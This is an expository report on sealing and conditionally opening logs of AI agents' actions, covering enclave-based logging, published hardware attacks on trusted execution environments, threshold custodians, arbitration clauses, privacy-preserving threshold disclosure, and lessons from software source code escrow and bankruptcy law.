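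**Restricted release of the conversation key.** CORDE encrypts past conversations and stores them outside the enclave, where another copy of the agent could later load them. If that copy were bound to log B instead of log A, its disclosures would not appear in log A. To prevent this, log A keeps the conversation key and releases it only to an enclave that runs the approved agent program and is bound to log A. A sealed-record service could use the same rule to ensure that every machine with the opening key writes to the same public log.

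Shiina and colleagues tested CORDE on AppWorld, a set of tasks in which agents use imitations of services such as Amazon and Spotify. The model ran on an Nvidia H100 GPU. Over 723 tasks, the average time per task rose from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, or 0.44%. All 13,402 tool requests that arrived outside the enclave matched a log entry. The overhead was low partly because running the model took almost all the time. With a model ten times as fast, the same 0.8 seconds of logging per task would add about 5%.

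CORDE's guarantee assumes that the company won't cheat in ways users could detect, because it wants to keep their trust. The company could, for example, log a message that only it can decrypt. The entry would be complete, but the user could not tell what the company had learned. It could also shut down the log, and users might mistake the error for an ordinary crash. The assumption is plausible for a company that depends on its reputation, but less so for a buyer with €72,000 at stake in a single dispute.

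CORDE also does not decide disputes. If the buyer's agent ran on it, the log would show the order the agent sent to the supplier. The buyer could read this entry, and anyone with the log's public key could verify a copy, but the supplier could not get a copy without the buyer's consent. No custodian or arbitrator has to approve a disclosure, which only has to be logged. A sealed record also needs a check that the request meets the opening condition.

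### Rollback and lost machines

An enclave loses its memory when the machine restarts, so a program that must survive a restart has to store its state on an ordinary disk. Encryption stops the host from reading or altering the stored state, but not from restoring an older copy. Suppose the release program allows three openings per dispute. After the supplier has used all three, the host could restore a copy saved before the first opening, and the count would return to zero. The old copy is authentic, so it decrypts without an error. The rollback could also restore a permission that the firms had withdrawn.

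CORDE's log detects rollbacks by keeping its latest state in the enclave's memory and checking the disk against it. But a crash can destroy both that state and the log's private key, so the prototype runs the log on three machines that hold the same state and agree on each new entry.

*Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) presents software for this. The framework separates the companies that run the machines from the consortium that governs the service, so the two firms and an auditor could control the release program while a cloud company supplied the hardware.

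If one of the three machines fails, the other two keep running, and a replacement receives the keys after passing attestation. If too many fail at once, CORDE has to start a new log with a new key, and users can no longer retrieve their old entries. A sealed-record service with the same design would lose every unopened record. The framework supports disaster recovery with recovery shares, but CORDE does not assume them. Someone would have to keep those shares, so the firms would still need custodians.

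Replication also gives attackers more places to steal the key. Suppose each machine independently has a 5% chance of failing permanently and a 5% chance of being compromised. With three machines, the chance of losing the key because two or more fail is 0.725%. The chance that an attacker steals it from at least one machine is 14.3%, compared with 5% for a single machine.

### Attacks on the hardware

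Researchers published at least five attacks on these products in 2025 and 2026. DDR4 is the older generation of server memory and DDR5 is the newer one.

| Attack | Products | Access and cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Physical access; about $50 | Ability to read and change SGX-protected memory |
| WireTap (2025) | SGX with DDR4 | Physical access; about $1,000 | Keys that sign attestation reports |
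| TEE.fail (2025) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Physical access; under $1,000 | Attestation keys from a fully updated Intel machine, signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
| Fabricked (2026) | SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software; no physical access | Ability to read and change protected memory, forged reports |
| DDRop (2026) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Brief physical access and control of the software; $159 in parts | On TDX, protected memory and forged reports; less on SEV-SNP |

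eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* compares the costs of the first two attacks and notes that the tools are easy to buy online. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, point out that earlier work had put the cost of similar equipment at about $170,000.

A stolen attestation key does more damage than a stolen data key. Chuang and colleagues could use a stolen attestation key to sign valid reports for programs that were running without any protection. They also extracted a key from a node of Secret, a blockchain whose validators all share one master key, and used it to obtain the master key. Because the master key was replicated on every validator, breaking one node exposed the whole network. According to SecurityWeek, their attack also breaks attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, because that attestation relies on the protected virtual machines.

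*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) explains that none of the three affected products guarantees that a program reads the current contents of its memory instead of an older version. CORDE's protection against rollback assumes that the host cannot restore an old state inside the enclave. *DDRop* did not test CORDE, but CORDE's prototype runs on SEV-SNP, which the paper found lacks this guarantee.

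The chip makers' replies depended mainly on whether an attack needed physical access. Intel classed Battering RAM and WireTap as outside the protection it offers and did not plan to list them as official vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position for the newer memory. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also rules out fixes, and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to another physical attack. Both companies responded to DDRop in the same way, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, which adds that no simple software patch can fix the problem.

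AMD released firmware fixes for the Fabricked attack, which needs no physical access. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* mentions only a possible loss of integrity, but Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the researchers could also read protected memory. AMD sometimes also fixes flaws that attackers need physical access to exploit. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for one such flaw, even though the company considers it out of scope.

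These replies are consistent with products meant for guarded data centres. But many customers buy these products because they do not want to trust the data centre's operator. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion as ways to get the necessary access. SecurityWeek gives a similar list for Battering RAM.

Intel advises customers to find out how well the machines they rely on are physically protected. Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain services now check a machine's location or accept only particular processors. Such restrictions are easy to apply to sealed records, because the two firms need only a few machines and can name each processor in the contract. The buyer should not host the enclave, because it would have both physical access to the machine and a motive to attack it.

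### A key that protects years of records

An attacker who steals the key to a sealed log can expose every record sealed under it, including those from years before the theft, rather than just an hour of messages as with a key that protects one hour's chat. Changing the key afterwards does not protect ciphertexts the attacker has already copied. A 5% chance of theft each year becomes about a 40% chance over ten years.

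The host will probably have to replace the machine during those ten years. Each time, the old enclave gives the key to a new one after checking its attestation report, so one forged report during a transfer is enough to steal the key. Keeping the old machine is also risky. In March 2026, a researcher claimed to have extracted a key from an older Intel platform. Intel (2026) replied that he had tested machines without the latest protections and had used flaws dating back as far as 2017. A server that stays in service only because it holds the key to old records could easily end up without the latest protections too.

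The firms can limit the damage by using a new key each month, but only if different machines hold the keys. An enclave with all 120 monthly keys from ten years could lose them all at once.

### Combining hardware and custodians

The firms can also keep the five custodians and have each hold its key share in an enclave. Each enclave checks the request and the public log, then releases only a decryption share.

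| Arrangement | Needed to read a record secretly | Enough to block an opening |
|---|---|---|
| One enclave | Breaking one machine | The host switches it off, or it fails |
| Five custodians with ordinary servers | Three dishonest or hacked custodians | Three absent or unwilling custodians |
| Five custodians with an enclave each | Breaking three enclaves | Three custodians who are absent, unwilling or have a failed machine |

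The key shares must also stay separate during the opening. EigenAI, which reruns disputed model outputs, rebuilds the private key in one enclave, so an attacker who breaks that enclave during a single dispute gets the whole key. Threshold ElGamal avoids this by decrypting without rebuilding the key.

Enclaves add more protection against hackers than against dishonest custodians. A hacker who takes over a custodian's ordinary server can copy its key share, but an enclave should prevent this unless it has a flaw like the one behind Fabricked. A dishonest custodian has physical access to the machine and can attack it with $159 in parts, if it has the skill. Suppose 5% of custodians are dishonest and half of these can break their own enclave. Using enclaves then cuts the chance of a secret reading under 3-of-5 from 0.116% to 0.015%. However, if hardware failures raise each custodian's chance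 of being unavailable from 5% to 7%, the chance that an opening fails rises from 0.116% to 0.31%.

Using different kinds of chips protects mainly against software attacks, because an attacker can exploit one flaw remotely on every machine of the same kind. The earlier limit of two custodians per cloud provider or country should therefore apply to chip makers too. SGX and TDX count as one product here, since Chuang and colleagues found that attestation for both depends on the same Intel component. An existing service for recovering PIN-protected keys splits each key among Intel, AMD and Amazon hardware in three companies' clouds.

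Using different chips helps less against physical attacks, because TEE.fail and DDRop each affect both Intel and AMD. If two custodians use Intel and two use AMD, one kind of attack could expose four key shares, one more than the threshold. The attacker would still have to reach three separate machines, so the custodians should keep them in different buildings with different staff. If all five enclaves run the same release program, a mistake in its rules could open the wrong record whatever chips the custodians use.

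## Under what conditions may a record be opened, and who decides?

The two firms agree on an opening condition before they seal anything, and custodians and enclaves both apply it. The condition can be as simple as a date, or it can require somebody to weigh evidence from both sides. The table starts with the conditions that require the least judgment from custodians.

| Condition | What custodians receive | How somebody could deceive them |
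|---|---|---|
| A date | The time | Tamper with their clocks |
| A fact that a program can check | A signed reading, such as a delivered quantity | Enter a false figure at the source |
| Consent of both firms | Two signatures | Steal a signing key, or pressure an employee who can sign |
| Order from a court or arbitrator | The signed order | Forge it, or win it with false evidence |
| Complaints from several people | Matching complaints from identified people | Invent complainants |
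| Demand from a regulator | A letter with its legal basis and scope | Impersonate the regulator, or use a real inquiry as a pretext |

A court order requires little judgement from the custodians because a judge has normally heard both sides. They have to confirm that the order is genuine and open only the entries it covers. A regulator's demand requires more judgement because the regulator is also the investigator, and the custodians may be the first outsiders to ask whether the regulator needs every entry it lists. They should confirm any demand by calling a number they looked up themselves.

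Consent covers only the people who sign, so it may be a less safe condition than it looks. The buyer and the supplier could agree to open an entry that contains a rival supplier's quote, and the rival would have no say.

### A clause for the disputed order

The two firms could put the following terms in their supply contract. The amounts and deadlines are only examples.

| Point | Term |
|---|---|
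| Who may ask | Either firm, if the two disagree about an order between them and at least €5,000 depends on the answer |
| Entries | All sealed entries of both firms with that order number; the arbitrator may add earlier entries that these refer to |
| Showing | A signed statement of what each side claims, with the delivery note, the invoice and the letters in which they disagreed |
| Notice and objection | The requesting firm enters its request in the public log and sends it to the other firm the same day; the other firm has 7 days to object or to name further entries |
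| Decision | An independent arbitrator decides within 10 days, and allows the opening only if the entries are likely to settle the disagreement and ordinary documents cannot |
| Appeal | Either firm may ask a second arbitrator for a review within 3 days; the review takes at most 7 days |
| Release | The custodians send their decryption shares, encrypted to the arbitrator's key, within 2 days |
| Readers | The arbitrator reads the entries first and blacks out whatever does not concern the dispute; the firms' outside lawyers see the rest, but their sales and purchasing staff do not |
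| Cost | The requesting firm pays in advance; the arbitrator may later charge the fees to the firm that lost or acted in bad faith |
| Payment meanwhile | The buyer pays for the 400 units that nobody disputes |
| Later use | Only in this dispute; everyone deletes the plaintext 60 days after the final award |

A contested request takes up to 29 days under these terms.

An arbitrator usually has little power over people who never agreed to the arbitration, so each custodian has to promise in its own contract to follow the arbitrator's orders. The operator should put a hash of the clause in every ciphertext's label so that neither firm can produce a different version in a dispute. The firms can correct a badly written clause for records already sealed, but only if both sign the change and the custodians accept it.

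A clause in a supply contract does not help outsiders, such as a job applicant whom a recruiting agent has rejected. IETF's *Agent Contestability Bindings* (2026), an individual's draft rather than an adopted standard, would attach similar information to the agent's authorisation. The data specifies the forum, who may file a complaint and how, the procedure, the time limits, and whether filing suspends the agent's action.

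### Attaching the clause to an agent's purchase

Agents may also buy from suppliers with whom their firms have no contract. In June 2026, the American Arbitration Association announced an open standard for such purchases, the Legal Context Protocol. The association runs it with Integra Ledger, and the founding contributors include Google and IBM.

The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes how the protocol records the terms of an agent's purchase. Before an agent commits to a purchase, it retrieves the seller's terms, hashes them and compares the result with the hash that the seller quoted. If they match, the agent proceeds, the hash goes into the payment record, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. In a dispute, either side can hash its copy again to prove which terms applied. The protocol does not prescribe any terms or delay or block payments.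 The association stresses that the protocol proves what the parties agreed but does not make the agreement enforceable.

A draft of the protocol's legal notes, Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E*, distinguishes four levels:

1. The seller publishes its terms at a known address.
2. The seller also publishes their hash, so nobody can rewrite them afterwards.
3. The buyer's key signs the hash, the details of the agreement and the time.
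4. The terms also specify how and where the parties will resolve disputes.

A sample record in the Legal Context Protocol draft names the association's own commercial arbitration rules. Such a record could also state the condition for opening sealed records. According to the draft, arbitration awards can generally be enforced more broadly across borders than national court judgments, which would suit a buyer and a supplier in different countries.

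In the order dispute, the protocol would settle which terms applied. It would settle the quantity only if the agent had signed it along with the terms, and it would not show what the manager saw on her screen. The parties could therefore use the protocol to agree on a condition for opening the record, but it does not replace the sealed log.

The protocol's hash has no salt, which is harmless when the terms are public. But anyone who knows the rest of a private contract could find its price by testing guesses against the hash, as with the unsalted order entry.

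According to the draft, no binding authority has decided whether an agent that buys under terms at the first level has accepted them on its owner's behalf. Consumer protection law can also override terms that would otherwise be valid. An opening condition that a company's agent imposes on a consumer might therefore be unenforceable even though everyone can prove its exact wording.

### Conditions that a program can check

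A program can easily check a signed order by verifying the arbitrator's signature, comparing the record's hash with the one in the order, and confirming that the order has not expired. These checks prove that somebody used the arbitrator's key, but not that she signed the order herself, so the firms may want two signatures for large openings.

A program that triggers an opening when certain events occur needs information from outside. Many proposals for such programs use smart contracts, which run on all of a blockchain's computers at once, so neither firm can change or stop one alone. A smart contract can check payments on its own blockchain but not deliveries to a warehouse. If the condition is that the carrier has delivered more than 1,000 units and the buyer has not paid after 30 days, an outside data source, called an oracle, must report the delivery. If the carrier copies the quantity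 from the supplier's form, the supplier can trigger the opening by writing a false number. Using three oracles doesn't prevent this if all of them copy the same form.

A smart contract cannot hold the key, because everyone who runs the contract can read its data. It can only log that the condition for opening has been met, and the custodians or an enclave must then open the record.

A record can be set to open on a given date without anyone having to ask the custodians. The sender can use the same kind of encryption as in the searchable log, with a future time in place of the keyword. A group of servers publishes the matching private key when that time arrives. The League of Entropy's network publishes values that can serve as these keys. As with the delayed notices of secret orders, nobody can postpone the release, or cancel it if the firms settle early. The key is public, so the sender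 needs a second layer of encryption to limit who can read the record.

### A hidden spending limit

Some conditions for opening a sealed record depend on a number inside it. An enclave could decrypt the record and check the number, but that requires special hardware. In 2023, Markulf Kohlweiss and colleagues introduced an alternative that doesn't, called privacy-preserving blueprints, which let an authority read encrypted data only if a hidden value passes a test the authority fixed in advance. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Blueprints for Threshold Comparison*, by Tiwari, Eldridge and Green, presents a version for amounts above a secret limit. They designed it for private cryptocurrencies, where an authority may want to see large payments without reading small ones. For comparison, American law requires banks to report cash transactions over $10,000.

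In the buyer's case, an auditor could set a secret limit of €45,000 per order, or 45 in thousands of euros. The auditor publishes one row of encryption keys for the tens digit and another for the units digit. Tens keys 0 to 4 and units keys 0 to 5 are decoys. Nobody, including the auditor, can decrypt anything encrypted under a decoy, and only the auditor can tell the decoys from the working keys.

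For an order worth €47,000, the buyer's software attaches three ciphertexts to the sealed record:

1. It encrypts the record's data key under tens key 4. This is a decoy, so the auditor cannot read it.
2. It encrypts a random mask under tens key 5, one higher than the order's own digit. This key works, so the auditor obtains the mask.
3. It encrypts the data key under units key 7 and covers the result with the mask. The auditor removes the mask, decrypts the data key and opens the record.

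The auditor uses only the lowest working tens key, 5, for the mask. If the order's tens digit were 3, the software would have encrypted the mask under key 4, a decoy, and the record would stay sealed.

| Order value | Tens digit | Units digit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| €8,000 (400 units) | 0, below the limit's 4 | Irrelevant | Stays sealed |
| €43,000 | 4, equal | 3, below the limit's 5 | Stays sealed |
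| €47,000 | 4, equal | 7, above | Opens |
| €80,000 (4,000 units) | 8, above | Irrelevant | Opens |

A zero-knowledge proof shows that the software built the ciphertexts correctly. It must also show that the encrypted value matches the one in the committed record, or the buyer could attach ciphertexts for €8,000 to an order for €80,000.

Tiwari and colleagues produced the ciphertexts and proof for a 32-bit number in 4.42 seconds and estimated the combined size at 1,600 bytes. If all 1,000 log entries needed them, this would take about 74 minutes and 1.6 MB. They also implemented a more general method, which took 11.95 seconds and about 13 KB per number. The general method reveals only the message, whereas the faster one also reveals some leading digits of a value above the limit. This leak is harmless here because the auditor can read the whole record in that case anyway.

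The protection for smaller orders holds even if an attacker takes over the auditor's systems. However, the auditor could set the limit to zero from the start and read practically everything. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the authority publish a commitment to its secret input so that selected outsiders can check it.

The buyer's agent could also split an €80,000 order into two orders of €40,000, and both would stay sealed. Keeping the limit secret makes this harder to do on purpose. Bernardo David and colleagues have a scheme that adds up several payments and opens once the total passes the limit, but according to Tiwari and colleagues, it needs 385 KB per payment to allow payments of up to 1,000 units of currency.

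### Why "the agent exceeded its authority" is hard to code

The test correctly opens the record of the €80,000 order, but the agent may still have had authority to place it. The manager may have raised the limit for this supplier in an email (actual authority). The buyer may have paid for several earlier orders above the limit, giving the supplier good reason to think the agent could place them (apparent authority). The buyer may also have learned of the order and accepted the goods (ratification).

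Adding exceptions to the program does not remove the need for judgment. With the rule "unless a manager approved the order", somebody still has to decide what the manager approved if the approval field shows that she saw 400 on her screen and the agent ordered 4,000.

The Legal Context Protocol draft lets a buyer declare limits on what its agent may accept or sign. *Appendix E* treats a signature within these limits as authorised, but warns sellers that a signature alone does not settle every question of authority. IETF's *ADRP* (2026), another individual draft, divides disputes similarly. Under it, code can settle whether an agent took a particular action, but can settle whether the agent's owner wanted that action only if the owner wrote machine-readable criteria beforehand. If the criteria are missing or too vague, the dispute goes to arbitration.

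A useful rule for the buyer's log would therefore be narrower: "The order exceeds €45,000 and has no approval entry." A program can check this and alert an auditor. The arbitrator can then decide what it means for the agent's authority.

### Waiting for several complaints

A rejected job applicant may suspect that a recruiting agent discriminates but fear the consequences of complaining alone. An allegation escrow would hold the complaint until others accuse the same company. Arun and colleagues describe Project Callisto, which has run such an escrow for sexual assault reports at 13 universities with over 100,000 students. It releases a complaint when it receives a second one against the same person. Survivors who visited its website were five times as likely to report the crime as those who did not, although many visitors may already have been thinking about reporting.

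In Arun and colleagues' design, each complainant chooses how many complaints there must be, including their own, before theirs is released. Suppose three people accuse the same company and choose thresholds of two, three and five. All three complaints stay sealed, because the third does not count until there are five, which leaves the second short of three and the first short of two. If a fourth person joins and chooses three, the system releases the complaints with thresholds of two, three and three, while the one with a threshold of five stays sealed. A recruiting agent's entries about the three applicants could be opened under the same condition.

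A company could file a false complaint against itself to find out whether anyone else has complained. Arun and colleagues cannot prevent this, but they link each complaint to the filer's real identity, which an authority learns when the complaint is released. A false complaint also reveals only the complaints that become public with it, so whoever files it cannot stay hidden by choosing a very high threshold. Linking complaints to real identities deters people who fear exposure, but it requires an honest identity check, so the company should not certify complainants itself.

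*Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (Cashman, 2026) studies a similar arrangement for open letters, in which an administrator publishes the names only when, say, 200 people have signed. The organiser may be collecting names to leak them. Some people may also sign in bad faith and withdraw as soon as the letter appears, leaving the others in a smaller group than promised. The threshold therefore needs a margin, so if applicants want at least five of them to remain and up to two might withdraw, the rule should require seven. In Cashman's ideal version, outsiders see neither the names nor the number of signatures before publication. A public count of complaints would similarly warn the recruiting company.

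### Requests in bad faith

The supplier might start a dispute just to read the buyer's spending limit and rival suppliers' prices. The signed statement and the delivery papers make it harder to invent a dispute, but the supplier can still cause a real one by deliberately sending too many parts. A fee does not deter the supplier if the prices are worth more than the fee. Controlling who reads the record is more effective, because the supplier gains little if only the arbitrator and outside lawyers see it. However, this restriction makes the case slower and more expensive, so a firm with a €6,000 claim may give up. The €5,000 minimum excludes smaller claims.

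Several narrow requests can also add up to a broad one. If the supplier disputes 30 orders with three entries each, it gets 90 entries. Yes-or-no tests are even easier to exploit. If an enclave will reveal whether the buyer's spending limit is above any number the supplier chooses, the supplier can halve the possible range each time by choosing its midpoint. It can then find a limit between €0 and €131,071 to the exact euro in 17 questions. With a privacy-preserving blueprint, the authority cannot do this to old records, because it fixed the threshold before the sender encrypted them.

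The custodians can count all openings against the same operator, including those requested by firms with the same owner as the requester. After 20 entries, say, a new arbitrator would have to review the requests together. A supplier can evade the count by making requests through firms whose ownership it hides. The review also delays honest cases about an agent that makes the same mistake in hundreds of orders.

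Emergency powers are the easiest to abuse because they leave little time to check a request. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customer data to hackers who posed as police and sent forged emergency requests. An emergency rule might be needed when an agent is still damaging other people's systems, but not for an order for parts. The rule could cover only entries from the past few hours and require the custodians to notify the operator within a day. An outside reviewer could then examine every case.

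Requiring an additional custodian in emergencies makes an opening much more likely to fail. If each custodian has a 30% chance of not answering within an hour at night, an opening that needs three of five approvals fails 16% of the time, and one that needs four fails 47% of the time.

### When a court orders the operator to produce its own copy

A court does not need the custodians to open a record if the operator has kept a readable copy. The copyright case against OpenAI shows how much a court can demand. The New York Times sued in December 2023 over the use of its articles to build ChatGPT, and the Times and other publishers wanted users' conversations as evidence.

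According to the National Law Review (2026), OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million anonymised conversations, but wanted to hand over only those that involved the plaintiffs' works. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that the other conversations could be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Judge Wang relied on three safeguards for users' privacy. The sample had been cut from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, identifying details were removed, and a court order limits how the parties may use the material.

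OpenAI objected to the order in November 2025, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it on 5 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the company introduced a filter against reproducing protected text.

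The publishers then accused OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence and of misrepresenting how well it could search its logs (Free Speech Center, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). OpenAI accused the publishers of invading the privacy of people unconnected to the case. In August, OpenAI asked the court to reject penalties that could bar it from relying on the 20 million conversations (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*).

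By then, the sample had become useful to OpenAI. On 4 September, when it asked for a judgment without a trial, OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026). That is about one in 830,000. The figure is OpenAI's own, but nobody could have calculated such a rate from the conversations it originally wanted to hand over. On 2 November, the parties were still waiting for a ruling (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

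The same problem could arise with the buyer's log. If the supplier claims that the buyer's agent often adds a zero to its orders, three entries about one order cannot show how often this happens. The arbitrator would need a random sample of orders, including correct ones. Somebody would also have to remove the names of employees and rival suppliers before the lawyers saw the sample. OpenAI could do this because it had the plaintext. With sealed records, either the arbitrator has to read the originals first or an enclave has to remove the names.

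The buyer could avoid such an order by deleting its readable copy after sealing each record, but it probably needs the copy to run its business. A court may also forbid the deletion. *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) describes the publishers' request that OpenAI preserve all its future output logs. OpenAI had already told the court that it was reluctant to preserve everything, because users ask for deletion and many privacy laws give them that right.

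If no readable copy exists, the court can order the custodians within its jurisdiction to cooperate. Under the earlier limit of two custodians per country, no single national court can compel three. This protects the record from an abusive government, but it can also obstruct a fair court. A court with power over the buyer can instead order the buyer to consent to the opening. If the supplier also consents, the custodians in every country can act on the two signatures. If the buyer is bankrupt, its insolvency administrator may be able to sign instead.

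## What has software source code escrow shown about conditional release?

Companies have left secrets with third parties under written release conditions for about fifty years. *Software source code escrow agreement and legal obstacles of its execution* (Štorha, 2020) traces source code escrow to the American software industry of the 1970s. A software supplier normally delivers only the compiled program, which a computer can run but people can hardly read or change. *Software Licenses, Source Code Escrows, and Trustee Powers* (Raymond) compares the compiled program to a meal and the source code to its recipe, which a customer who depends on the dish needs if the restaurant closes. The supplier therefore deposits the source code with an escrow agent, who hands it to the customer if the supplier fails.

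In June 2018, Louisiana's Joint Legislative Committee on the Budget (2018) reviewed a contract for gaming software from IGT Global Solutions. The attached escrow agreement is a standard form from the escrow company Iron Mountain. It names IGT as the depositor, but the customer's name is blank and nobody has signed it. The customer can request the code in four situations:

- IGT breaches the main contract, and the customer has to take over its work.
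- IGT fails "to function as a going concern or operate in the ordinary course".
- A receiver or similar official takes over IGT's assets, and the appointment lasts more than 60 days.
- IGT files for bankruptcy, or its creditors force it into a bankruptcy that lasts more than 60 days.

On his website, Roger Clarke argues that suppliers probably default far more often than they go out of business. Some withdraw a product that sells badly, or stop supporting it on older machines. The first condition may therefore matter most in practice, but it is also the easiest to dispute.

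### From request to delivery

Under the Iron Mountain form, a release has up to five steps:

1. The customer sends the agent a release request.
2. The agent notifies IGT within five business days.
3. IGT has 20 business days to send "contrary instructions", a signed statement that "a Release Condition has not occurred or has been cured".
4. If IGT does not reply, the agent delivers the code, provided nobody owes it undisputed fees.
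5. If IGT objects, the agent keeps the code until IGT gives way, both sides agree, or an arbitrator or court decides.

An undisputed release can take five weeks. A disputed one takes longer, and IGT can start a dispute with a one-sentence letter. The agent does not have to "inquire into the truth of, or evaluate the merit of, any statement". Each side then appoints an arbitrator, and these two choose a third, who decides alone. The form limits written arguments to 10 pages and the hearing to two days, but it sets no deadline for choosing the arbitrator or deciding the case. The agent can also hand the dispute to a court. The losing side pays the winner's legal costs, which should discourage false objections except from a supplier that is already insolvent.

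Raymond describes a rarer arrangement called demand release, in which the escrow agent delivers the code as soon as the customer asks. A software supplier that disagrees must seek a remedy afterwards. This would not work for the parts buyer's log, because the supplier in that dispute would already have read the rival quotes before any remedy was possible.

Some agreements also restrict who can ask for the code. Under one agreement with the escrow company SourceFile, published by ICANN (the organisation that coordinates internet domain names), the customer can enforce a release only if its licence is in force, it is not in default and SourceFile's fees are paid. A customer that withholds payment because the software does not work might therefore be unable to get the code it needs for repairs.

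Under the Iron Mountain form, the customer may use the delivered code only to preserve the benefits of the main contract and must keep the code confidential. The customer also needs permission to copy the code, and SCL's *Escrow Agreements* recommends that this permission cover outside contractors. According to Morgan Lewis' *Contract Corner Source Code Escrow Part 2* (2014), the right to use the code typically lasts as long as the original licence.

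### Deposits that nobody has tested

The customer normally cannot see the deposit until its release, when the supplier may no longer be around to fix it. Kilpatrick Townsend's *Software Source Code Escrow Agreements* advises depositing everything a reasonably technical person needs to run, maintain and modify the software, including compiling instructions, build scripts, specifications and other companies' components. EscrowTech sells escrow, and its page *The Purpose of Software Escrow (And How to Do It Right)* lists poor documentation, missing build instructions and missing updates as common problems.

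Deposits also go out of date. Escrow London's *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template* requires the supplier to deposit a new copy after each release of the product. Under the Iron Mountain form, the customer must check whether updates have arrived, unless someone pays $450 a year for reminders and notices. Iron Mountain compares each delivery with the supplier's description but has "no other obligation regarding the completeness, accuracy, or functionality of the Deposit Material". It sells more thorough tests separately. Iron Mountain's prices, listed below, come from the form in the Joint Legislative Committee on the Budget's file.

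| Check | What the agent does | What it can find | What it can miss | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | Compares the delivery with its description | A missing disc | Faults inside the files | Included |
| File list | Reads the files, lists and classifies them, scans for viruses | Unreadable or infected files | Missing build instructions | $2,750 |
| Level 1: inventory | Looks for documentation and lists the tools needed to build the program | Missing instructions, compilers or libraries | Code that does not compile | $5,250 or a quote |
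| Level 2: compile | Recreates the supplier's development environment and builds the program | Missing modules, build errors | An outdated version | By quote |
| Level 3: comparison | Compares the result with the program the customer runs | An old or altered version | Problems with installing it elsewhere | By quote |
| Level 4: usability | Installs the program and runs agreed tests | Missing settings, faults in the tested functions | Faults the tests do not cover | By quote |

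A higher level does not always include the ones below it. Level 4, the most demanding test, includes the results of levels 1 and 2 but not the comparison in level 3, so last year's version of the software could pass it. Every test also covers only the version the escrow agent held on the day of the test.

Level 3 is closest to what a sealed record needs because it compares the deposit with something the supplier does not control. For the disputed order, the supplier's own log entry could serve as that comparison.

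There seem to be no reliable public figures on how many deposits fail these tests or how many are ever released. Mezrich (2001), in *Source Code Escrow*, doubts that customers need escrow at all, citing the short life of software, the rarity of releases and the move to open-source programs, whose code anyone can read. He also criticises escrow agents' terms on confidentiality, liability and indemnity.

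The Iron Mountain form supports the last criticism. It limits most claims to one year's fees, with exceptions such as gross negligence. At the listed prices of $1,150 for the account and $850 for a customer's access, the limit could be as low as $2,000, even if the customer's whole business depends on the software. A custodian with the same limit would have little to lose financially from handling its key share carelessly.

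The rarity of releases is a weaker objection. Raymond notes that customers also use escrow as leverage when they are unhappy with a supplier's support, so a deposit can be useful even if it is never released. Sealed records could work the same way. A buyer that knows its entry records 4,000 may pay the invoice before anybody asks the custodians to open it. But the leverage works only if both sides expect the deposit to be usable. Mezrich's point about the short life of software does not apply to sealed records, because an order entry from last March is just as useful as evidence years later.

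### When the supplier is bankrupt

Bankruptcy is one of the main reasons for having an escrow agreement, but it is also when release is most uncertain under American law. A bankruptcy filing automatically stops, or stays, most lawsuits against the debtor and most attempts to take control of its property. A trustee, or the debtor itself under court supervision, then decides which unfinished contracts to keep or reject.

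In 1985, a federal appeals court let Richmond Metal Finishers, a bankrupt company, reject its technology licence with Lubrizol. Lubrizol lost the right to use the technology and could claim only damages, from a company that had no money. The court admitted its decision could discourage firms from dealing with struggling businesses, but said only Congress could change the rule.

In 1988, the U.S. Congress protected customers of bankrupt licensors by adding section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code. If the trustee rejects a licence, the customer can treat it as ended or keep its rights to the intellectual property as they stood just before the filing. These include rights under "any agreement supplementary to" the licence, which is why the Iron Mountain form states that it is supplementary to the main contract. Before the trustee decides, the customer can demand in writing that the trustee not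 interfere with the customer's contractual right to get the code from the agent. According to FindLaw's *Bankruptcy Code Section 365(n) Protects Licensees Right to Continued Use*, the section gives no rights to anything the supplier creates after the filing, and the customer cannot force the supplier to keep its other promises. The customer may therefore get the code but no further maintenance.

Section 365(e) is a further problem because it generally invalidates clauses that change a contract solely because one side has become insolvent or filed for bankruptcy. At least two of the four conditions in the Iron Mountain form are clauses of this kind. Raymond found no case settling whether section 365(n) keeps them valid. He recommends tying release to a serious breach or to the trustee's rejection of the licence. He thinks the customer's position is strongest after a rejection and weakest if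 the trustee keeps the contract and continues to perform it.

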